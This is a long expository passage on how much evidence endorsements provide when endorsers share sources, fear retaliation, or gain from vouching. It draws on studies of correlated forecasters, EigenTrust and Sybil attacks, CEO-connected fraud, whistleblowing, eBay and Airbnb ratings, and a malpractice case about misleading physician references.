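According to Barnett, one opinion depends completely on another if knowing the second would let you predict the first with certainty. This can be true of people who have had no contact. In his example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people use the way they strut. Each method is right 90% of the time and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says a particular chicken is female and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think either sex equally likely, because everyone who used the strut was bound to give the same answer.

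The example also counts against Lackey's explanation of why parrots add nothing, since the chicken-sexers are all equally rational and their number still doesn't matter. A company's staff could be in the same position if they all judge the chief executive's honesty by how openly she seems to answer questions at a weekly meeting, and all get the same impression. The thousandth employee's endorsement would then add nothing to the first.

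An opinion can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer if he gets anything from one to five, and writes the opposite if he gets a six. He is right more often than not, but once you have seen Beth's answer, you can learn only about the die from his. In another case, Dawn surveys three friends and adopts their most popular answer. She may be more reliable than any of the three, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard theirs. Similarly, a manager who assures the board that everyone he has asked trusts the chief executive adds no evidence if the board has asked the same people.

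*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, a 2021 economics paper, models opinions with one origin as separately distorted versions of the same signal. Its example is financial consultants who base their recommendations on the same dataset. A client who hears many recommendations can average out the distortions, but no number of consultants can tell the client more than the dataset would.

Endorsements can also come to share an origin when everyone is reasoning well, as in the information cascades that economists study and that Coady uses to qualify his defence of numbers. Suppose staff sign a letter endorsing their leader one after another, and each can see who has already signed. Each also has a private impression of the leader, and these impressions are equally reliable. The first two people have good impressions and sign. The third has a bad one, but two good impressions outweigh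 it, so she reasonably signs too. The fourth realises that the third would have signed either way, so he learns nothing from her signature and is in the same position she was. From then on everybody signs, whatever they privately think. A board that asked each person before they knew what the others had said would have heard the third person's doubts.

### The effective number of endorsers

Colleagues' judgments usually depend partly on one another. When sources estimate a quantity, as in an economic forecast or a score out of ten, a simple way to measure the effect of this dependence is to calculate how many independent sources would give as much information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that this number is smaller than the number of dependent sources, often remarkably so.

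As Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, explain, the method is to find the number of independent sources that would leave the same amount of error. Suppose that *n* sources are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average, which measures how far it tends to be from the truth, is

(variance of one source) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

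For *m* independent sources, it is the variance of one source divided by *m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number of sources.

| Actual number | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 700 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ten people count as 2.7 independent people and seven hundred count as 3.3. No crowd can count as more than 1/*r* independent people, where *r* is the correlation, because averaging removes the errors peculiar to each person but leaves the errors they share. The same ceiling appears in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, a 2012 paper on combining forecasts. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how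 little an extra correlated expert usually adds. In a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters, *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that averages became more accurate as the number of forecasters grew, but that the gains shrank sharply.

The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, so we can't infer it from how often they agree. Competent judges agree largely because they are right. Barnett notes that if two students each get five answers in six right, their answers must match at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met.

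The formula holds for averaged measurements but not exactly for yes-or-no votes. *Tell Me Why* (2025) derives a version for likelihood ratios, assuming their logarithms are normally distributed. By that rule, ten endorsers with a ratio of 1.5 each and a correlation of 0.3 have a combined ratio of about 3.0, which would take the board from 50% to 75%. Ten independent endorsers would take it to 98%. A colleague who can only sign or not sign doesn't fit the assumption, so the rule is only a rough guide. With votes, everyone can also be wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in twenty million questions. A correlation of 0.2 in the quantities underlying their answers raised this to about once in 2,000.

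### When everyone agrees

So far, extra endorsers have added little or nothing, but they have not done any harm. They can do harm if there is some chance that everybody would have endorsed the leader regardless, perhaps because a senior manager is standing over them. Suppose that this chance is 20%, whether or not she is trustworthy. Otherwise each colleague decides independently and praises her with the usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The ratio for unanimous praise from *n* colleagues is

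(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6ⁿ)

| Colleagues, all praising | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with the 20% chance | Board's 50% then becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50 | over 600 million | 1.02 | 51% |

The ratio peaks at six colleagues and then falls towards 1. Each colleague who decides freely has a 10% chance of refusing to praise even a trustworthy leader, so fifty such colleagues would all praise her only about once in 200 times. If all fifty do praise her, they would almost certainly have done so whether or not she was trustworthy, and the board has learned almost nothing.

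Lachlan Gunn and colleagues analysed this effect in 2016 in *Too good to be true*. In one of their examples, every witness at a police line-up picks the same man. Witnesses make mistakes, so a long run of identical answers suggests that something about the line-up made him stand out. Even a small chance of such a failure limits how confident anyone can become, and beyond a certain point each further identification weakens the case against him. The researchers compare this with a rule in ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit if it voted unanimously to convict someone of a capital crime.

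A single refusal can make the other endorsements believable. If nineteen of the twenty colleagues praise the chief executive and one declines, the board knows that they were not all bound to endorse her, so it can return to the independent probabilities. Each endorsement multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and the refusal counts against her by dividing it by 4, which gives a ratio of about 554.

The assumption that pressure is equally likely in both cases probably favors her too much. If there were a 30% chance that an untrustworthy leader would force everyone to sign, and a 10% chance that a trustworthy one would, the ratio for a very large unanimous group would approach 1/3. The board would then have to lower its estimate that she is trustworthy from 50% to 25%.

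### One witness against a majority

In a small group, one refusal can outweigh several endorsements. If three generous colleagues independently praise the chief executive and a fourth declines to, the ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 / 4, or about 0.84, and the board's confidence that she is trustworthy should fall from 50% to 46%.

This may seem to contradict Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if independent judges are each right more often than not, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any single judge, and becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. The theorem normally assumes that a judge is equally reliable whichever answer he gives, as Lahno (2014) points out in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, but judges are often more reliable when they give one answer than when they give the other.

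In Lahno's example, fishermen think there is a 10% chance of sharks around their island. Three equally competent lookouts stand on separate hills with equally good views. If there are sharks, each lookout has a 5% chance of seeing a fin, independently of the others. If there are none, nobody sees one. So if one lookout sees a fin and two do not, there are certainly sharks, even though the majority reports none. Even if all three see nothing, the chance of sharks falls only to 8.7%.

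Lahno proves that whenever one answer is stronger evidence than the other, some number of people giving the stronger answer will outweigh a group one person larger giving the weaker answer. Testimony about a leader's honesty is often unequal in this way. A colleague who watched her deceive somebody is like the lookout who saw the fin, and colleagues who never noticed a lie are like the other two. But the lookout example is so clear only because no lookout ever imagines a fin. A colleague may misunderstand what he saw, or invent it, so the board would need to ask him for details before letting his report outweigh the others.

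### Doubters who are no longer there

A board will never hear from such a colleague if he has already resigned. Suppose a company has hired 100 people, and on average 10 of them would come to doubt a trustworthy chief executive and 40 an untrustworthy one. If all the doubters resign, everyone who remains will praise her in either case. Their praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is even weaker evidence than the praise of the five echoes, who were at least repeating one person's real judgement.

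Praise from the remaining staff becomes weaker evidence as more doubters leave, even if some stay. If half of the doubters leave, a trustworthy leader has 5 doubters among 95 remaining staff and an untrustworthy one has 20 among 80. The ratio for one employee's praise drops from 1.5 to about 1.26. If nine-tenths of them leave, it drops to about 1.05. This can happen without anyone being pressured, even if every remaining employee is sincere and formed an opinion independently.

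The missing evidence is the number of people who left, 10 in one case and 40 in the other. An outsider can learn more by asking how many people have resigned, and speaking to some of them, than by collecting more praise from those who stayed. People also leave for better pay or a shorter commute, so the outsider should compare the number with resignations at similar companies. Selection during hiring is harder to detect. If the chief executive interviews every candidate and hires the ones who admire her, the doubters never join, so an outsider won't find them among former employees.

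A letter's organisers can produce a similar effect by announcing how many people signed but not how many they asked. If they asked 100 people, the board should expect sixty signatures for an untrustworthy leader, but sixty looks like strong support when the board doesn't know how many were asked.

### Endorsers who argue with each other

Good endorsers can give better evidence by talking to one another, even if their verdicts are then no longer independent. Suppose that two colleagues, judging independently, would each praise a trustworthy leader with the usual probability of 0.9 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.6. Praise from both would have a joint ratio of 2.25. If they compare notes first, each may catch something the other missed. They might then always give the same verdict, and praise a trustworthy leader with probability 0.9 but an untrustworthy one with probability only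 0.3. Their joint praise would then have a ratio of 3. A board that had heard one of them would learn nothing more from the other, but it would still be better informed than if the two had never spoken.

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén tried to prove that agreement is more reliable among experts who make up their own minds, other things being equal. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, finds a flaw in the proof. It assumes that independent-minded groups and more dependent ones are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement must be about false claims. If Dellsén had instead assumed that the groups were equally likely to agree on a false claim, the same algebra would have shown that the dependent group's agreement was more reliable. Wright concludes that no purely formal proof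 is possible, because the result depends on how groups actually reason.

Wright himself claims that a group is less likely to accept something false if its members can criticise it from more directions. He calls this critical triangulation. It gives experts a reason to think for themselves, since someone who takes a colleague's word never uses her own knowledge to look for faults. But thinking for oneself is of limited use if everyone has had the same training, because ten identical experts who decide separately are more like one person checking the same evidence ten times. On a question about unemployment, for example, three macroeconomists from the Federal Reserve would probably overlook more than a group of one of them, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist.

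A more varied group may also agree less often about things that are true. Its agreement is therefore stronger evidence only if the extra criticism reduces false agreement more than it reduces agreement in general. Wright thinks this is plausible for real experts but does not claim to have proved it. It seems plausible for colleagues too. If a finance director, an engineer and a former supplier have argued about the chief executive and ended up trusting her, their trust is probably better evidence than that of three people from her private office, because she would find it harder to deceive them all in the same way.

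### Whether people notice shared sources

People do not reliably allow for shared sources. In 2019 Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil published four experiments in which participants read reports that supported the same conclusion and drew either on several original sources or on only one. Participants were about equally confident in both cases, even immediately after saying that several sources would be more convincing.

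Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, in an article published the same year, paid people to estimate a hidden number accurately. Some participants saw several independent signals. Others saw one signal directly, together with reports that each averaged that signal with a different one. Suppose the signals were 100, 40, 40 and 40. The best simple estimate is their average, 55. Someone in the second group would see 100, 70, 70 and 70, which average 77.5 because the 100 is included in every figure. Participants knew how the reports were produced, and most could do the arithmetic to recover the original signals, but many treated the reports as if they were independent. They did much better when the researchers drew their attention to the underlying signals.

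In 2022, Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes offered a more charitable explanation of the first set of results. Participants may have been unsure whether the original sources were independent, in which case it was sensible to give them little extra weight. When the researchers made this independence clear, people did give more weight to the claims with separate sources. The two explanations are reasonably compatible. People seem able to discount repeated evidence when they can see where it came from, but a list of signatures doesn't show where the signers' opinions came from.

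### Chains of endorsement and invented endorsers

An outsider who doesn't know the leader may not know the endorsers either, and will then want to know who vouches for them. In 2003, Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust to address this problem in file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another and some supply fakes.

Each member records how many satisfactory and unsatisfactory downloads it has had from every other member. EigenTrust subtracts the second number from the first, treats negative results as zero, and scales the results so that each member gives out a total of 1 unit of trust. It then calculates each member's score by adding up the trust others give it, each weighted by the giver's own score. New scores change the weights, so EigenTrust repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

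Another way to picture the result is as a person wandering through the network, moving at each step to a member whom the current one trusts. A member's score is the share of time the wanderer spends there. A ring of cheats who trust only one another would trap a wanderer who entered it. To prevent this, EigenTrust sends the wanderer, with a fixed probability at each step, to one of a few members whom the designers already trust.

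Suppose that 2% of the moves from honest members lead into such a ring. Without the returns, the ring would eventually collect all the trust in the network. With a 10% chance of return at each step, it collects about 15%, whether it has five members or five thousand. But if the returns led to a random account instead, and the cheats had created 90% of the accounts, the ring would collect about 92%. In the designers' simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake files, even when malicious members worked together. But it assumes that someone who supplies good files will also report honestly on others. The same kind of inference, from good conduct in one matter to good conduct in another, misled the cement cartel's customer.

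The cheats' extra accounts are an example of what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one person pretends to be many. John Douceur, who described it in 2002, argued that a network can almost never rule it out without a central authority to vouch for identities. Endorsements from these accounts are worse evidence than those from people who repeat what others say, because those people might have disagreed.

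Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 that one natural class of scoring methods cannot withstand such attacks. They called a method symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements and not on who the members are. Suppose that Ann has the highest score in a network and Bob has a lower one. Bob invents enough accounts to build a complete replica of the network, including a false Ann with all of her endorsements. The original and the replica have the same pattern, so a symmetric method has to give the false Ann, whom Bob controls, the same score as the real one. No symmetric method that ranks some members above others can prevent this.

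The solution is to give up symmetry and start from particular people. Cheng and Friedman studied methods in which trust flows outwards from a chosen member along chains of endorsement, and each endorsement can carry only a limited amount. Bob can connect as many invented accounts to his own as he likes, but trust reaches them only through the endorsements that real people have given him, so none of them can receive more than he could. A director who starts from two people she knows and follows their endorsements outwards is protected from ten thousand invented supporters in the same way. However, she will learn nothing about honest people whom those chains do not reach, and she will be badly misled if she was wrong about her two contacts.

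## When colleagues gain from vouching

The director who relies on two people she knows should also ask what each of them gains by speaking well of the chief executive. Suppose one is a business partner who has lent the chief executive a large sum, and the other is an employee who plans to sell her shares in the company next month. Both say the chief executive is honest, and both share her incentives in the ordinary sense that they do well when she does. But people use that phrase for two different situations, one in which praise becomes stronger evidence and one in which it becomes weaker.

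### Two kinds of stake

A climber who says that a friend can safely hold the rope, and then climbs on that rope, has a reason to be careful before she speaks because she is relying on being right. If a shopkeeper earns a commission on every climber he sends to a guide, he gains from being believed whether or not the guide is any good, so he has a reason to recommend every guide who pays him.

An employee who plans to sell her shares next month needs investors to trust the chief executive only until then. If a fraud comes to light a year later, the people who bought her shares will bear the loss. If she had to keep the shares for five years, a fraud that surfaced in that time would cost her money, but she might still gain by keeping quiet about one that she expected to stay hidden.

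The partner is a harder case. His loan to the chief executive was itself an endorsement. He could lose the money if she was dishonest, so the loan is good evidence that he trusted her then, at least to repay him. But now that she has the money, he may lose it if she is dishonest, whatever he tells the director, so the loan no longer gives him a reason to be careful about what he says. If he has begun to doubt her, his best hope of repayment may be that the board keeps her in her job.

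An endorser has reason to be careful only to the extent that he would lose more by vouching for an untrustworthy person than by saying nothing about her. For the partner, that difference may be close to zero, so the director can learn more from the date and terms of the loan than from the partner's assurances.

### When it pays to vouch

A simple rule shows how the two kinds of stake combine. Suppose that an endorser gains *B* by vouching, whatever the truth. If the agent is untrustworthy, this comes out with probability *r*, and the endorser then loses *L* for having vouched. An endorser whose confidence in the agent is *p* thinks there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the agent is untrustworthy, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *r* × *L*. Vouching pays if *B* is larger than this, which is the same as saying that

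*p* > 1 − *B* / (*rL*)

The right-hand side is the endorser's threshold. With invented values of *B* = 1, *L* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.8, so the endorser vouches only for people he is more than 80% confident in. If *r* drops to 0.1, the threshold is zero and he vouches for everyone except people he is certain are cheats.

To see how this affects the evidence, suppose a colleague has worked with 200 leaders, 100 of whom are trustworthy. He is 90% confident in 60 of them, 70% confident in 40, 30% confident in 40 and 10% confident in 60. His confidence levels are accurate, so 54 of the first group are trustworthy, 28 of the second, 12 of the third and 6 of the fourth. The table shows whom he would praise, with *B* fixed at 1 and *L* at 10.

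| Chance of exposure (*r*) | Confidence he needs | Trustworthy leaders he praises | Untrustworthy leaders he praises | Likelihood ratio of praise | Board's 50% after praise | Board's 50% after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 54 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 9 | 90% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 82 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 4.6 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.125 | 0.2 | 94 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 2.0 | 67% | 10% |
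| 0.1 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1 | 50% | He never refuses |

He knows the same things about the leaders in every row, so his praise is worth nine times as much in the first row as in the last only because he is more likely to suffer for a mistake. A larger reward has the same effect as a smaller risk. If *r* stays at 0.5 but vouching brings him 5 instead of 1, the threshold again falls to zero.

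The rule also implies that an endorser with nothing to gain would keep quiet unless he was certain, because he would be taking a risk for no reward. People usually need some benefit before they vouch for someone, even if it is only the pleasure of helping a friend. Paying endorsers for accuracy is one way to provide that benefit without encouraging them to overpraise.

If a leader punishes people who decline to praise her, an endorser who vouches gains *B* and also avoids the punishment. Suppose the punishment would reduce his payoff by 4. He then vouches whenever his confidence exceeds 1 − (1 + 4)/5, which is zero, even though the chance of exposure is still 0.5. A board looking only for bribes would miss this, since the leader has not given him anything.

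A decent colleague would also feel bad about praising a cheat even if nobody ever found out, which adds a loss that doesn't depend on exposure. If this loss is 4, the expected loss with *r* at 0.1 becomes (1 − *p*) × (1 + 4), and his threshold rises back to 0.8. So honest endorsers can give good evidence where the rule predicts none from selfish ones.

Someone with a conscience won't say what he doesn't believe, but his interests may have affected what he believes. In experiments in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file from a lawsuit, assigned one to each side, and rewarded them for predicting accurately what a judge would award. People on the plaintiff's side predicted larger awards than people on the defendant's. The gap was much smaller when people learned their side only after reading the file, which suggests that knowing their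 side beforehand had affected how the others read it, not just how they argued afterwards.

Suppose the same thing happens to the colleague in the table. He still praises only leaders in whom he is more than 80% confident, but because he would like the leaders to be honest, he is 85% confident in the 40 in whom he should be 70% confident. He now praises 82 trustworthy leaders and 18 untrustworthy ones, and the likelihood ratio of his praise falls from 9 to 4.6. He has not lied, so a board that judged only his sincerity would not notice anything wrong.

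### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it is false. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener but wants the listener to take a slightly different action from the one that is best for the listener.

Their best-known example can be put in terms of a board and a colleague. A leader deserves a score between 0 and 100, every score is equally likely, and only the colleague knows it. The board wants to give her the score she deserves, but the colleague wants her to get 10 points more. He can't credibly report a number, because if the board believed him he would add 10. The board would expect this and subtract 10, so he would add 20, and so on.

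But he can credibly say whether she is "poor" or "good" if he and the board both take "poor" to mean below 30. The board would then give a poor leader 15 and a good one 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If she deserves exactly 30, he would like her to get 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. If she deserves more, he prefers to say "good". If she deserves less, 65 is further than 15 from the score he wants, so he prefers to say "poor", and the board can believe him in either case.

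With a bias of only 1 point, he could credibly distinguish as many as seven grades of leader. Once the bias reaches 25 points, he can't convey anything, and the board should ignore him. The board can therefore usefully ask a mildly partial colleague whether a leader is a disaster, but not whether she is excellent or merely good. Even the first question is useless for the colleague in the bottom row of the table, because he wants the board to approve of every leader, however bad.

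### Executives who owe their jobs to the chief executive

Nobody has measured *B*, *L* and *r* for the colleagues of real chief executives. But researchers have studied whether people who depend on a leader are less likely to expose wrongdoing. Their results are relevant to praise too, because a colleague who would hide a fraud would presumably also vouch for the person who committed it.

*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) studied 2,736 American companies between 1996 and 2006 and found 309 cases of fraud in which the authorities or shareholders had named the chief executive. For each company and year, the researchers calculated what fraction of the four most senior executives below the chief executive had been appointed during her tenure, and the same fraction for the directors. People who owe their position to a chief executive may feel loyal to her or depend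 on her. The researchers pointed out that closeness could also prevent fraud, for example because colleagues who know a chief executive well can warn her that something is illegal.

Researchers see only the frauds that somebody discovers, so a company with few known frauds may be honest or may be good at hiding them. Khanna and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that jointly estimates the chance that a company commits fraud and the chance that the fraud is discovered. As Long (2015) reports in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*, a company whose chief executive had appointed all four top executives was 20% more likely to commit fraud than one whose chief executive had appointed none, and 12% less likely to be discovered if it did. For directors, the figures were 19% and 14%.

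These two effects partly cancel out in the public record. If fraud is 1.2 times as common and detection 0.88 times as likely, known frauds rise by only about 6%. An outsider who compared the two kinds of company by their scandals would miss most of the difference in fraud. So a clean record is weaker evidence of honesty at a company where the chief executive has picked her own colleagues.

Having gone to the same school, belonged to the same organisations or previously worked together had no significant effect on fraud or its detection. This is a little surprising given how much liking someone can distort judgement. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people feel less loyalty to a former classmate than to the person who gave them their job. Dependence on that person would explain the result just as well, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

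A third factor, such as a domineering personality, could also explain why a chief executive both replaces her colleagues and commits fraud. The researchers tried to rule this out by using events that change who appointed whom for unrelated reasons, including the deaths of executives and directors. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), an earlier summary, reports that the relationship survived these tests. The researchers also found only one safeguard that weakened the relationship, an independent audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts. Long doubts that the results still apply to financial reporting, because the big accounting frauds in the sample began before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules.

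When senior managers sign a letter supporting their chief executive, the board can at least find out how many of them she hired or promoted. It would be wrong to dismiss the signatures of those managers, since most chief executives who choose their own teams are not committing fraud. But the board might give more weight to a manager who was there before she arrived and whose job she doesn't control.

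### Staff who hold stock options

Ordinary employees seldom owe their jobs to the chief executive personally, but many have a financial interest in the company's share price. A stock option gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. The holder can profit if the market price rises above the fixed price, and can otherwise let the option lapse, losing only the hoped-for gain. When shares are inflated, an employee's gain from options therefore depends almost entirely on investors continuing to believe what they are told about the company.

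In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies that falsify their accounts give more options to employees below the executive level. False accounts usually exaggerate a company's performance, so an employee who exposed them would lower the value of her own options. The sample came from 784 shareholder lawsuits, according to Posner (2016), and included 663 companies, according to Fortune (2017).

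CFO reports that while these companies were misreporting, they granted their staff options worth an average of 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that were not accused of anything. Among the misreporting companies, those with an employee whistleblower had granted 1.37%, and those without one had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. Fortune adds that the accused companies' rate of issuing options fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped.

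Call and colleagues interpret these figures as consistent with managers using options to discourage whistleblowing. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan describes the evidence as largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. The pattern has other possible explanations. Fast-growing companies like to pay staff in options to save cash, and they are also under pressure to report good results. Companies whose staff blew the whistle may have had unhappier staff. The companies didn't assign the options at random, and the figures don't show what any employee knew.

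In these figures, insiders were less likely to speak up where they had more to lose, as the vouching rule predicts, whatever the managers intended. Being able to sell quickly may also matter. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* reports a 2018 finding by Rose, Brink and Norman that unrestricted stock, which an employee can sell at any time, reduces whistleblowing. This fits the case of the employee who plans to sell next month.

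If a thousand employees hold the same stock options, they have the same reason to think well of the chief executive, so their judgements are not conditionally independent.

Staff may still tell strangers what they would not tell an investor. Several researchers have looked for signs of misconduct on Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously. Yuan Ji, Oded Rozenbaum and Kyle Welch found that companies whose staff rated their culture poorly were more likely to face enforcement action over their accounts. Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang used the wording of reviews to predict which companies would later break rules of many kinds, and their predictions added information beyond what outsiders could already observe. Few of the reviewers can have known about a specific fraud, but the reviews are evidence that information about a company's conduct is fairly widespread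 among its staff, and that they will share some of it when it is safe to do so. However, because the reviews are anonymous, readers can't tell whether a reviewer is well placed to know or just resentful.

### Colleagues who keep quiet

The law in many American states requires doctors to report colleagues who are too ill, drunk or drugged to practise safely, and their professional code also asks them to report incompetent colleagues. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) surveyed a national sample of doctors in seven specialties to find out whether they reported such colleagues. Replies came from 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible doctors.

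In the previous three years, 309 of them, or 17%, had known directly of an impaired or incompetent colleague where they worked. Two-thirds of these said that they had reported the most recent one. The survey also asked the 309 whether they had ever failed to report someone in that time, and why:

- 19% had thought that someone else was dealing with it
- 15% had thought that nothing would happen as a result
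- 12% had feared retribution
- 10% had thought it was not their responsibility
- 9% had thought that the colleague would be punished too severely

Fear was one of several reasons colleagues stayed silent. The most common reason makes the silence of many colleagues less reassuring, since each may be quiet because the others are there.

DesRoches and colleagues found that doctors in the smallest practices were much less likely to have reported the colleague they knew about. After adjusting for other characteristics, 44% of those in practices with one or two doctors had done so, compared with 76% in hospitals and 77% in universities. The researchers suggest that doctors in small practices may not know how to make a report, or may depend on other doctors to send them patients. Doctors who had trained abroad were also less likely to report than those trained in the United States, at 45% against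 73%, perhaps because they felt more exposed to retaliation.

These percentages can be used to estimate roughly how strongly a colleague's silence suggests that a doctor is fit to practise. Suppose that a colleague would certainly know if a doctor were unfit, and would never report a fit one. Silence from a hospital colleague then gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.24, or about 4.2, in the doctor's favour. In a small practice, the ratio is 1/0.56, or about 1.8. A doctor's only partner probably sees more of his work than anyone else, yet the partner's silence is much weaker evidence than a hospital colleague's.

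The true ratios are probably lower. Doctors may not like to admit that they failed to report someone, so DesRoches and colleagues think silence was more common than their figures suggest. But nobody checked whether the colleagues in question were unfit. A comment in NEJM Clinician points out that incompetence is not always clear-cut in medicine, and some of the doctors who kept quiet may reasonably have been unsure.

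### Ratings and retaliation

Online marketplaces offer a better test of how retaliation affects praise, because they record millions of ratings and sometimes change their rating rules. After a sale on eBay, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each could see the other's rating as soon as it appeared. A buyer who gave a negative rating therefore risked getting one in return.

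Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. When each complained about the other, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time, typically within a day. The two ratings were much less closely related when the buyer rated second. Sellers seem to have waited for the buyer's rating and then responded in kind. Some may have hoped their own complaint would persuade the buyer to have both ratings deleted, which eBay allowed if both sides agreed.

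In 2007 eBay added a second set of ratings that sellers could see only as averages, but sellers kept retaliating against the ratings they could trace to individual buyers. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that sellers of electronics gave a negative or neutral rating to 37% of the buyers who had rated them negatively or neutrally, but to only 0.04% of the buyers who had rated them positively.

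In May 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative or neutral ratings. It had told users that January that buyers were afraid to be honest. Hui and colleagues found that the share of negative ratings then fell by half, even though buyers could now rate more freely, and formal disputes fell by 17%. The most likely explanation is that honest ratings had become a threat to bad sellers, so buyers soon had less to complain about.

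Researchers disagree about how this happened. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users and found that sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate after the change. They conclude that bad sellers behaved better. Hui and colleagues reply that the sample consisted largely of established sellers, who were unlikely to leave, and that bad sellers can also lose business without quitting. They attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to bad sellers losing business or leaving. On either account, buyers knew things about sellers that they did not reveal in their ratings while sellers could retaliate.

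eBay changed the rules for everyone at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the results. Airbnb, where travellers rent rooms from hosts, ran a randomised experiment. Some users' reviews appeared immediately, as on the old eBay. Other users' reviews stayed hidden until both sides had written one or the deadline had passed. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that when reviews stayed hidden, guests included criticism 12% more often and hosts 17% more often. Guests also gave hosts 31% fewer one-star ratings, apparently because they could no longer take revenge for a bad review.

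But the average rating that guests gave fell by only 0.25%. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) also reports that the change did not reduce the share of business going to worse hosts and guests. Fear of retaliation evidently explained only a small part of why Airbnb's ratings were so high.

Airbnb ratings were high partly because dissatisfied guests often wrote nothing. In one experiment, Airbnb offered some guests who had not yet reviewed their host a $25 coupon for doing so. They wrote 70% more reviews than guests who got no offer, and the share of five-star ratings was eight percentage points lower. Kindness may also keep ratings high. On Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, scores rose steadily, and by 2014 more than 80% were between 4.75 and 5 out of 5. Clients knew that a low public score could cost a freelancer future work,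 and they felt bad about giving one. Their private feedback did not rise in the same way.

Bolton et al. think similar retaliation affects what people say about their colleagues. It is probably worse among coworkers, because an employee who criticises her boss has to come back to work the next day, while an eBay buyer may never deal with the seller again. A board that wants to hear criticism should therefore take evidence in private, collect all of it before anyone can react, and approach people who haven't volunteered an opinion.

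### Dr Berry's references

Robert Berry was an anaesthetist in a small group practice at Lakeview Regional Medical Center in Louisiana. In November 2000, after nurses raised concerns, the hospital's managers found that he had been withdrawing large amounts of Demerol, an addictive painkiller, without recording why. His partners agreed that they had to monitor him. Three months later he failed to answer a call while on duty, and staff found him asleep, groggy and unfit to work. The partners fired him and wrote in their letter that his condition "puts our patients at significant risk".

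Sixty-eight days later, two of the partners who had signed that letter wrote references for him. Dr Dennis called him an excellent clinician who would be an asset to any anaesthesia service, and Dr Preau recommended him highly. Neither mentioned drugs or the dismissal. Judge Reavley's opinion for a federal appeals court in *Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* (2008) describes what followed.

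Kadlec Medical Center, a hospital in Washington State, received the references and sent Lakeview's hospital a detailed questionnaire asking about disciplinary action and signs of impairment. Lakeview's staff handled requests about fourteen doctors at that time and completed the forms for thirteen. For Dr Berry, they sent a short letter giving his dates on the staff, citing the large number of inquiries they had received. Kadlec took him on. In November 2002, Berry was using Demerol when a patient named Kimberley Jones stopped breathing after what should have been a fifteen-minute procedure and was left in a permanent vegetative state.

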